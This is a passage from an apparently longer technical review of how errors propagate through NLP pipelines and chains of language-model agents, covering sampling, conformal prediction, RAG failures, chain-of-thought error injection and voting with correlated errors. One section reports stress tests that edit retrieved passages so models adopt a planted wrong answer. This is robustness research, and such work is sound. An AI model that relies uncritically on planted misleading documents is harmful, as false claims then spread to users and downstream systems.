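A k-best list keeps more of this information. The parser passes on its k highest-scoring trees, the role labeller processes each one, and the system picks the result with the best combined score. But the list can contain duplicates. The 50 best analyses from Finkel and colleagues' parser contained only about 25 different trees, because the parser could build the same tree in several ways. In a longer pipeline, each stage also trims the list, so few of the early alternatives may survive to the end. If a component takes a list of 50 from each of three others, there are 125,000 combinations to consider.

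Finkel and colleagues proposed sampling instead.

1. Draw one output from the first stage at random, so that an output with a probability of 0.4 comes up 40 per cent of the time.
2. Give it to the next stage, draw an output there in the same way, and continue to the end of the pipeline.
3. Repeat the whole run many times (they used 25 or 50 runs).
4. Return the final answer that came up most often.

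With enough runs, the vote approximates a sum over every possible intermediate output. For a parser followed by one other stage, this is

P(answer) = Σ P(parse) · P(answer | parse)

Suppose a parser gives three trees probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first tree leads to the answer "no" and the other two lead to "yes". A pipeline that passes on only the most probable tree answers "no". A pipeline that samples trees is more likely to answer "yes", because the two trees that lead to it have a combined probability of 0.6.

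Finkel and colleagues tested this on role labelling and on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage supports another. In one example, the system must decide whether a text about research on coffee and disease supports the claim that coffee has health benefits. The role labelling scores below are F-measures for the main roles, without extras such as time and place.

| Task | Best output only | 50-best list | Sampling |
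|---|---|---|---|
| Role labelling, Penn Treebank | 78.50 | 79.24 | 79.18 |
| Role labelling, Brown corpus | 68.00 | 69.13 | 69.16 |
| Entailment, accuracy (%) | 59.13 | not reported | 60.88 |

Sampling and the 50-best list were about equally good, although sampling produced about 25 per cent more candidate labellings on the Brown corpus. Both helped more on the Brown corpus, probably because the parser had trained on Penn Treebank text and its top-ranked parse was less reliable elsewhere. The entailment gain was 14 of 800 pairs, so some of it could be due to chance.

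These gains are small compared with the 11 points that Toutanova's labeller lost when it used automatic parses instead of gold ones, even allowing for the differences between the two systems. Sampling can help only where the parser gives reasonable probability to a tree that leads to the right answer. If the parser gives a mistake very high probability, nearly every sample contains it and the vote selects the wrong answer.

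Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, passed probabilities to the next model in the pipeline. If a tagger gives a word a 0.7 chance of being a noun and a 0.3 chance of being a verb, the parser weights the evidence for each tag by its probability. Doing this exactly was too slow because some of the parser's features depend on the tags of four words, and 46 possible tags give about 4.5 million combinations for every possible link. Bunescu therefore treated the tags as independent and dropped the unlikely ones.

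The parser's accuracy rose only from 88.51 to 88.70 per cent, as its tagger was already right 96.25 per cent of the time and left few errors to correct. The gain was larger in a system that used a parser's output, which is less reliable than a tagger's, to find mentions of people. That system's combined score for precision and recall rose from 74.38 to 76.78. The method therefore seems most useful where the upstream model is weak, as long as that model's probabilities still help predict when it is wrong.

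### Training on the input a component will receive

Another remedy is to change how the next component uses the upstream output, without changing the output itself. If the glossing model for Irabu had been trained on the tagger's output, it could have learned how reliable each tag was. The tagger was right on seven of the ten occurrences of *ga* for which Shimoji gives results, so a well-trained model would use the tag as good evidence, along with the surrounding words.

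A tagger makes unusually few mistakes on the sentences it trained on, so developers can't run it on those sentences and usually use jackknifing instead.

1. Split the training sentences into ten parts.
2. Train a tagger on nine parts and use it to tag the tenth.
3. Repeat until every part has tags from a tagger that did not train on it.
4. Train the downstream model on these tags, with the gold answers for its own task as targets.

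Ng and Curran prepared their parsers' training data this way. The parser then trains on roughly the kinds and numbers of errors it will encounter in use. But it also adapts to one tagger's faults, so a developer who later installs a better tagger may have to retrain the parser too.

Lê and Fokkens provide the best evidence here that exposure to mistakes helps, although their parser trained on its own mistakes rather than on another model's. A greedy parser's mistakes can lead to more mistakes, so the total can grow with the square of the length of the task. Lê and Fokkens took a parser trained only on correct decisions and trained it further with reinforcement learning. For each sentence, the parser randomly generated eight parses, many containing mistakes, and the reward was the number of correct links in the finished parse.

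They also ran a useful control, which used the same kind of reward but only the correct sequence of decisions.

| Training | Propagated errors | Other errors | Propagated share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,399 | 3,778 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct decisions only | 1,124 | 3,286 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, sampled parses | 992 | 3,353 | 22.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the change in training objective, since the control alone removed 767 of the 5,177 errors. Training on sampled parses removed another 132 propagated errors, while other errors rose slightly. This pattern is expected if training on flawed parses mainly helps the parser avoid further errors after a mistake.

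Even so, more than a fifth of the remaining errors were propagated from earlier ones. In a greedy parser, some early decisions make the correct tree unreachable, and training cannot help the parser recover it afterwards. Similarly, training a component in a chain cannot restore information it needs if the upstream output has lost it.

### Solving two tasks with one model

A joint model predicts the outputs of several stages together, so evidence from a later task can change the answer to an earlier one. If a parse leaves a verb with no plausible subject, a joint model can count this against the parse. Finkel and colleagues wanted this kind of feedback, but their own method lacks it because it passes samples only from earlier stages to later ones.

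Joint models have a mixed record. Bunescu cites two systems from 2004 that beat the equivalent pipelines. One tagged words and found noun phrases together, and the other jointly split citations into fields and matched citations of the same paper. But Bunescu also cites a failed attempt by Charles Sutton and Andrew McCallum in 2005 to combine parsing with role labelling. This failure is discouraging because role labelling suffers so much from bad parses. A joint model must search over combinations of outputs, and the number of possible parses alone grows exponentially with sentence length.

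Neural networks make it easier to build a joint model, because several tasks can share one network that turns the text into numbers. Ren and colleagues compared their chain of three separate models with a joint model. The chain's macro-F1 was higher on all three tasks, by 0.014 for offensiveness, 0.071 for whether there was a target and 0.007 for the type of target. But the chain needed three times as many weights and took 12.4 milliseconds per tweet, compared with 7.4 for the joint model.

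The result provides little evidence about error propagation. Ren and colleagues scored each task on its own official test set, which for the second and third tasks contained only tweets that truly belonged at that stage. The first model's mistakes therefore could not lower the other models' scores, which removed the chain's main disadvantage. They also trained each design only once for this comparison. In repeated runs of the chain, the score for the second task had a standard deviation of 0.037, so the advantage of 0.071 is less certain than it looks. The other two differences are too small for me to choose a design based on them.

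### Putting a guarantee on the whole chain

Developers who can't prevent errors from propagating would still benefit from knowing which outputs to distrust. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the example of a medical report, for which the set might contain several diseases and would include the right one with a probability that the user chooses.

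For one model and a target of 90 per cent, the procedure is short.

1. Take 1,000 examples with known answers that played no part in training. For each, compute how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Sort these scores from low to high and use the 901st as the threshold.
3. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

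The set will contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires that shuffling the new inputs together with the calibration examples would make no statistical difference.

A coverage guarantee for each stage does not guarantee the same coverage for the whole chain. If each of three stages produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one 90 per cent of the time, and the stages fail independently, all three sets contain the right answer only 72.9 per cent of the time. The traditional fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure rate among the stages. To keep the chain's failure rate within 10 per cent, each of the three stages may fail at most 3.3 per cent of the time. This is safe but often stricter than necessary, because several stages may fail on the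 same input.

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, proposes a simpler method called Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal prediction. For each calibration example, it keeps only the worst score from any stage and sets one threshold q on these worst scores. The scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ of three stages are all at or below q exactly when the largest of them is:

s₁ ≤ q, s₂ ≤ q and s₃ ≤ q ⇔ max(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≤ q

The guarantee for one model therefore carries over to the whole chain, with no assumption that the stages fail independently.

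Kotte tested it on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types.

| Target coverage (%) | Separate thresholds (%) | Bonferroni (%) | PASC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| 90 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| 80 | 65.7 | 88.7 | 76.6 |

The mathematics is sound, but the experiment does not show that the sets contained the right answers. According to the paper's formulas, the scores came from the models' predicted labels rather than the correct ones. A stage that predicts a wrong label with high confidence therefore gets a low score and counts as covered. The percentages in the table measure only how often the models were confident enough to pass.

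PASC also fell short of the 80 per cent target. The calibration and test sentences probably differed somewhat, since first-stage coverage was 86.0 per cent on the original split and 90.2 per cent after reshuffling, against a target of 90. On tweets and Wikipedia text, PASC and Bonferroni both reached 100 per cent coverage. A threshold that every input passes cannot be used to detect bad outputs, although Kotte presents this result as robustness.

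If its scores were based on correct labels, a user could use the method to decide when to send a case to a person, but it wouldn't show which stage to repair. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* tries to identify that stage by splitting the final prediction error into a part for each of two stages. *Modular and Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Sequential Models via Residual Decomposition* (2025) points out that a change in the data often affects one stage more than the other, so retraining the whole pipeline may be unnecessary.

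### Speech translation as the test case

All of these remedies keep some form of the earlier stage's task. Researchers can test the more drastic remedy of removing it in speech translation, where a direct model can turn audio into translated text without producing a transcript.

The argument for direct models is that transcribing speech first forces an early choice between words and discards part of the signal. A recogniser has to write down one of two words that sound alike, even if the translator could easily have chosen between them from the rest of the sentence. The transcript may also lose tone of voice. "You're leaving" can be a statement or a question, and if the recogniser leaves out the question mark, the translator has no way to distinguish the two. A direct model can still mistake one word for another, but training adjusts the whole model to produce a good translation rather than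 a good transcript.

Chains can draw on more training data than direct models, and developers can also apply the remedies above by passing several transcripts to the translator or training it on transcripts with realistic errors. Comparing a direct model with a chain that uses neither remedy therefore understates how well chains can perform.

The success of chains in the 2025 IWSLT competition is useful evidence about which system to build today, at least for simultaneous translation, where the system starts translating before the speaker has finished. It is weaker evidence about error propagation, because teams differ in data, model size and engineering as well as in whether they use a chain or a direct model.

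Scarce training data might explain why direct models beat chains on the Nigerian languages of *NaijaS2ST*, but it could just as easily have favoured the chains. A weak recogniser gives a chain worse transcripts to translate, but direct models need recordings paired with translations, which are even scarcer.

A fairer test would train both designs on the same data and add a third condition, the chain with gold transcripts. If the direct model beat the ordinary chain but lost to the chain with gold transcripts, recognition errors would be the likely reason it beat the ordinary chain. If it beat both, it would have to be a better translator or be using information in the audio that a perfect transcript leaves out.

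## How a false statement changes form in a chain of language models

Bunescu's tagger passed on a probability for each tag, so the parser could give less weight to doubtful ones. Chains of LLMs usually pass on prose with no confidence scores, and the source of a claim often disappears at the first handoff. The sentence "costs were $71.2 billion" looks the same whether a model copied the figure from a company's accounts or made it up. The next model may use the figure in a calculation or cite it to support a conclusion, and after that nobody can find the mistake by looking up the original number.

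### Missing documents and misleading documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question and an LLM writes an answer from them. The search can miss a passage that the answer depends on or return one that is wrong. These failures have different effects and need different repairs.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about visual evidence in long documents, compares models' scores with retrieved pages and with gold pages to measure the effect of missing a page. When the top three retrieved pages included every page needed, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than they did with gold pages. When the search missed a needed page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

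Better search would have helped the Gemini models much less in the same test. Even with every page they needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87 per cent of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Retrieving more passages can make this problem worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages kept raising the chance of including the right one, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then fell.

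A retrieval failure leads to a false statement when the LLM answers without the document it needed. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 failures, of which 29 were guesses or misguided answers after incomplete retrieval. How often this happens depends partly on the product's settings. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial systems on questions their documents didn't cover. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. A system that declines to answer at least doesn't pass a false statement to the next stage.

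An LLM is less likely to decline to answer when the search returns a misleading document, because it has no obvious gap to notice. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing one statement in a passage so that the passage supported a wrong answer. They counted how often a model adopted that answer, using only questions it had answered correctly without documents. In one example, a model had correctly answered "Tomb Raider", and the edited passage supported "Uncharted". The model kept its answer when the prompt allowed its own knowledge to override the documents, but switched to "Uncharted" when the prompt made the documents the main source of truth, even where they seemed mistaken.

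The table gives the average share of correct answers that the false one replaced on TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions.

| Systems | Documents take priority (%) | Own knowledge may override (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other API models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Four search agents trained with reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 37.5 |

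The search agents did worst, perhaps because training made them rely on whatever a search returns. The groups can be compared only roughly, since each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The effect of the instruction is clearer because it appeared in every model. Telling the models to trust the documents also had little visible benefit, as average accuracy on unedited passages changed by half a point or less in each group. But these are trivia questions, many of which the models could already answer without the documents. A developer whose system answers questions about a company's private records has little choice but to tell it to trust the documents.

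Other tests have found greater damage. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5 per cent of the questions in one benchmark correctly without documents and 42.0 per cent with misleading ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 became steadily less accurate as the share of misleading passages rose. Misleading passages also made the wrong answers seem more credible, which matters a great deal if the next model has no access to the passages.

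### The hallucination snowball

A false figure has more chances to change form in a longer chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain of four LLM agents that wrote financial reports.

1. A researcher extracted figures from a company's filings.
2. An analyst used those figures to calculate changes and ratios.
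3. A writer turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
4. A reviewer checked the report for internal consistency, without access to the filings.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The researcher reports $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3 per cent, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because its numbers agree with each other. Correcting the original figure would no longer be enough, because the growth rate and its explanation are now wrong too.

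The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark based on real company filings. It altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two methods then checked for the errors after each agent. GPT-4o read the text for suspicious claims without a reference to compare them with, and a simple program compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher agent's unaltered text.

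| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o (%) | Found by the program (%) | Found by at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer's | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. A checker has to work back from a growth rate to the two amounts behind it to find the error. The reviewer made little difference because it mostly edited the text.

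The fall in GPT-4o's detection rate from 72.0 to 50.9 per cent is weak evidence for Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the chain disguised the errors, because some of the altered figures may have dropped out of the text. In a later run of the chain without any checks, the share of altered figures still in the text fell from 96.8 per cent after the researcher to 60.7 per cent at the end. If the same happened here, and every error GPT-4o detected was a figure still in the text, it would have found 74 per cent of the remaining errors at the start and 84 per cent at the end, so detection would have improved. This calculation is rough because the two runs used different models, and a false growth rate can stay in the text after the figure it came from has gone.

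### Where to put the checks

The later experiment compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check on the finished report, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs.

| Checks | Altered figures that survived (%) | Reports with no altered figures (%) | Consistency score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 18.6 | 4.16 |
| At the end | 58.4 | 20.0 | 4.44 |
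| At every handoff | 16.2 | 68.6 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment can't show that, because the checks also differed in what they could do. Those at the handoffs marked wrong figures and told the next agent to use corrected ones, while the check at the end could not correct anything. Wrong figures were therefore bound to survive about as often with the final check as with no check. A fairer test would let the final check send a faulty report back to the writer.

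All of the checks also had access to reference answers, which a company writing a new report would not have. The company could instead compare the researcher's figures with the filings, but it might extract the wrong number from a filing. The rate of 16.2 per cent is best seen as what handoff checks can achieve with a nearly perfect reference.

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the altered figures respectively. Singh and Pawar multiply the corresponding miss rates to predict how many errors would escape all three:

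0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

If the misses had been independent, the three checks together would have caught 89.4 per cent, but they caught 76.9 per cent. The second and third checks caught only about five figures that the first had missed. All three ran the same program, so a figure in a format that the program couldn't match at one handoff would often go unmatched at the next.

The rate of 10.7 per cent at the last handoff is also misleading, because the earlier checks had already removed most of the altered figures and only 24.6 per cent were still in the writer's text. The three checks flagged roughly 78, 74 and 43 per cent of the altered figures still present at each stage. Singh and Pawar interpret the 10.7 per cent rate as a sign that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. Errors in finished prose do seem harder to catch, but much less so than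 the original rates suggest.

Checking the researcher's figures first still seems sensible. That check accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and it was a numerical comparison that required little computation and raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. The experiment favoured it, though, because every error was already in the researcher's text. The check could not have caught a mistake the analyst made with correct figures.

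Correcting the errors also left gaps in some reports. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never reached the report. These gaps probably explain part of the drop in the consistency score. Singh and Pawar measured that drop as 0.51 points against the chain with a check at the end. That check changed nothing in its reports, so the unchecked chain is an equally good comparison, and against it the drop was only 0.23 points. The score also did not measure factual accuracy, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

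### Inserting an error into one model's reasoning

Much the same thing can happen inside a single model. LLMs often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike the writer in the financial chain, the model still has the original question in its input at every step.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions written by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Of 21,238 continuations, 27.8 per cent carried the error through to a wrong answer, 26.9 per cent corrected it, and 45.3 per cent reached the right answer as though the altered step weren't there.

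The split between correcting and bypassing is unreliable. An LLM classified the continuations, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions, the bypassed share of those with right answers ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Human annotators judged many of the supposed corrections to be bypasses. The propagated share is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong.

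That share varied widely with the task and the model.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BBH, harder reasoning | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Jia and Mu attribute the pattern to problem difficulty. The model can solve an easy problem from the question, with little need for its written steps, but on a hard problem it depends on those steps and follows them even when one is wrong. For Gemma, an altered number led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5 per cent on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH.

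In the statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8 per cent, but the type of alteration mattered more than this suggests on some tasks. On the multistep arithmetic problems, false statements in words led to a wrong answer 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for altered numbers. An error seems to do most harm when the remaining work uses it.

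The BBH figures are probably too high. Human reviewers checked a random sample and found that 24 per cent of the BBH continuations had propagated the error, compared with 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. The reviewers still found more propagation on BBH than on MMLU (15 per cent) or GSM8K (none).

DeepSeek's model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, propagated far fewer errors on the two harder sets. This suggests that such training helps a model recover from errors, although Jia and Mu kept only its longer solutions, which may have changed the mix of problems. They didn't test any model with 70 billion parameters or more, so the rates may not apply to the largest systems.

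### Early errors and late errors

Jia and Mu found that earlier errors in the reasoning propagated more often. Errors a quarter of the way through propagated in 33.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.4 per cent at the halfway point and 22.5 per cent three quarters of the way through. This seems natural, since more of the work depends on an early step.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, had reported the opposite, that later errors lowered accuracy more. They altered steps in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue. In four-step solutions, changing a number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at step 2, 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. They suggest that the model becomes more committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on, and so less able to correct itself.

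A simpler explanation is that an error in the last step leaves no later steps in which to fix it. Their other results support this. Replacing an arithmetic operator in step 2 lowered accuracy by 44.0 points in two-step solutions, where it was the last step, but by only 17.9 points in three-step solutions, where another step followed. Jia and Mu's latest position was three quarters of the way through, which usually left the model some later steps in which to correct the error.

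The evidence about late errors is also inconsistent within the paper. An appendix gives nearly equal losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues don't reconcile these figures with those in the main text. A developer deciding which reasoning steps to check would have good reason to check the final one, but not to assume that risk rises steadily from the first step to the last.

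### When a model reads its own mistakes

An inserted error can make one answer wrong and also make a model less accurate on later steps that don't depend on the error. The experiments on the last digit of an arithmetic answer showed this second effect, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured it over much longer tasks.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns.

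A wrong total would make every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still declined. Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline, so the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

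Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level in smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and it fell in the largest models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that because models are trained to predict likely continuations, a history full of mistakes makes more mistakes likely. In the two-state model, the fresh error rate would then rise with every error that remains in the history.

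The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern, or each turn may have started fresh because the system removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Removing the history also helped models without such reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

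Removing history isn't always possible, because an agent may need earlier results. Results from newer models are also less reassuring than those for Qwen3. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in earlier turns can lead models to wrong answers even on questions they answer confidently when those mistakes are absent. The extent varied by model. After two earlier mistakes, the correlation between a model's accuracy with and without them was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions that were easier for Gemini without the mistakes mostly remained easier with them.

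### What decides between propagation and correction

The difficulty of the remaining work matters because a stage that can solve the problem on its own doesn't need the faulty text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter that increased by one at each step, and the counter stayed reliable where the running total had failed. Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits, as the running total required, so less can go wrong at each step.

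Access to the source matters more when a stage can't work out the answer itself. The reviewer in the financial chain had no filings, so it could only check the report for internal consistency. By contrast, in *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains in which every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The topics included photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, which the models presumably knew well. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

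This is evidence that a chain doesn't have to make false statements worse. It's weaker evidence that the agents corrected them, because factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some true ones. The experiment also had no matching chains in which agents lacked the original question, so it doesn't show how much the question helped.

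Noticing that evidence is missing is of limited use if no stage can recover it. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) used GLM-5.2 to process 60 consumer complaint cases in decision, audit and escalation stages, and damaged the evidence by shortening it, removing parts of it or adding contradictions. Every correctly formatted audit of the damaged cases noted the damage, but none of the correctly formatted escalation outputs recovered from it. Damaging the evidence didn't make the outputs less likely to be correctly formatted, so a format check alone would have missed these failures. The exact rates should be treated with caution because the study tested only one model and took the labels for success and recovery from that model's own outputs.

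A source also helps only while the claim is specific enough for a later stage to compare with it. It is easier to check "costs were $71.2 billion" against a filing than "supply chain disruptions raised costs". Without a source, a checker can only judge whether a claim sounds plausible. Singh and Pawar gave four models the researcher's text, before any other agent had rewritten it, and asked them to find the altered figures. The models found 71 to 98 per cent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the altered dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs could plausibly be several billion dollars higher or lower.

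Developers could keep claims checkable by passing each figure in its own labelled field with a citation, and having the writer add prose only at the end. The analyst's growth rate would then come with the two amounts it was calculated from, and a program could repeat the calculation. Singh and Pawar mention this design but didn't compare it with their checks at the handoffs.

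## Parallel agents, voting and checkers

A developer can ask several models the same question and use the answer most of them give. This can remove errors even when nobody knows which answers are wrong, but only if the models tend to fail on different questions.

### Three components and a vote

Suppose three components each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

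0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three components are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. With nine such components, the error rate would fall below 0.1 per cent. Voting helps only if the components are right more than half the time. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, a vote of three would be right only 35 per cent of the time.

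Suppose three components vote on whether a caller accepted an offer, and all three read the same automatic transcript. If the speech recogniser dropped the word "not", all three will probably give the same wrong answer, and voting won't correct it. If such errors make every component wrong on 10 per cent of calls, the system can't be right on more than 90 per cent, however many components vote.

A shared blind spot has the same effect even when the input is correct. If all three components fail on the same 10 per cent of questions, the vote fails on them too, and its accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

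Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a formula from reliability engineering that splits a component's failures into two parts. A fraction γ has a common cause that defeats every component at once, and the rest are independent. For components that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, it gives these error rates:

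| Share of errors with a common cause (γ) | Vote of three wrong (%) | Vote of nine wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| A quarter | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Half | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| All | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When half the errors have a common cause, six extra components remove less than one percentage point of error.

### Why the average correlation can mislead

Researchers often summarise shared errors as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. A standard formula converts the average correlation among n voters into a number of effective votes:

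n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ, so it never exceeds four when the correlation is 0.25. But the formula describes how much the share of votes varies from question to question and doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

Two invented panels show the difference. In both, each voter is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.25.

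- In panel A, a fifth of the questions are hard. Voters are wrong 40 per cent of the time on these and 2.5 per cent of the time on the others.
- In panel B, a tenth of the questions are hard. Voters are wrong 55 per cent of the time on these and 5 per cent of the time on the others.

With unlimited voters, panel A's error rate is zero and panel B's is 10 per cent, because on hard questions most voters in panel A are still right, while most in panel B are wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With only three voters, panel B does slightly better, with an error rate of 6.4 per cent against panel A's 7.2 per cent.

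Instead of adding voters, a developer could spend the extra computation on letting one agent think for longer. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a large enough vote is more accurate than longer thinking only if the error rate left by the voters' shared failures is lower than the error rate the single agent approaches as it thinks for longer.

A common model assumes that every question has a shared level of difficulty and that each voter adds some noise of its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of an unlimited vote under this assumption:

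floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here e is one voter's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying difficulty scores, not between their right and wrong answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to correlations measured among open models from different families. These correlations mostly ranged from 0.24 to 0.85. For agents that are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the floor is about 4 per cent at a correlation of 0.24 and 18 per cent at 0.85.

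### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models make the same errors far more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face's questions, compared with 13 per cent for random choices, and 60 per cent of the time on Helm's, compared with 33 per cent.

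Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent in a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

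The best single model often beats the panel. Kohli found this on two further datasets, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models answering legal questions.

| Panel and task | Majority vote right (%) | Best single model right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, MNLI sentence pairs | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Nine models, SNLI sentence pairs | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Nine models, AlphaNLI explanations | 88.7 | 91.2 |
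| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 84.3 | 90.5 |

This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because it assumes that a developer knows in advance which model is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3 per cent of the time, less often than the panel. A vote can protect against a poor choice of model even when the best model is more accurate than the vote.

The Colombian study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and concludes that the group collectively has the knowledge. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The study provides much better evidence about shared errors with its finding that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

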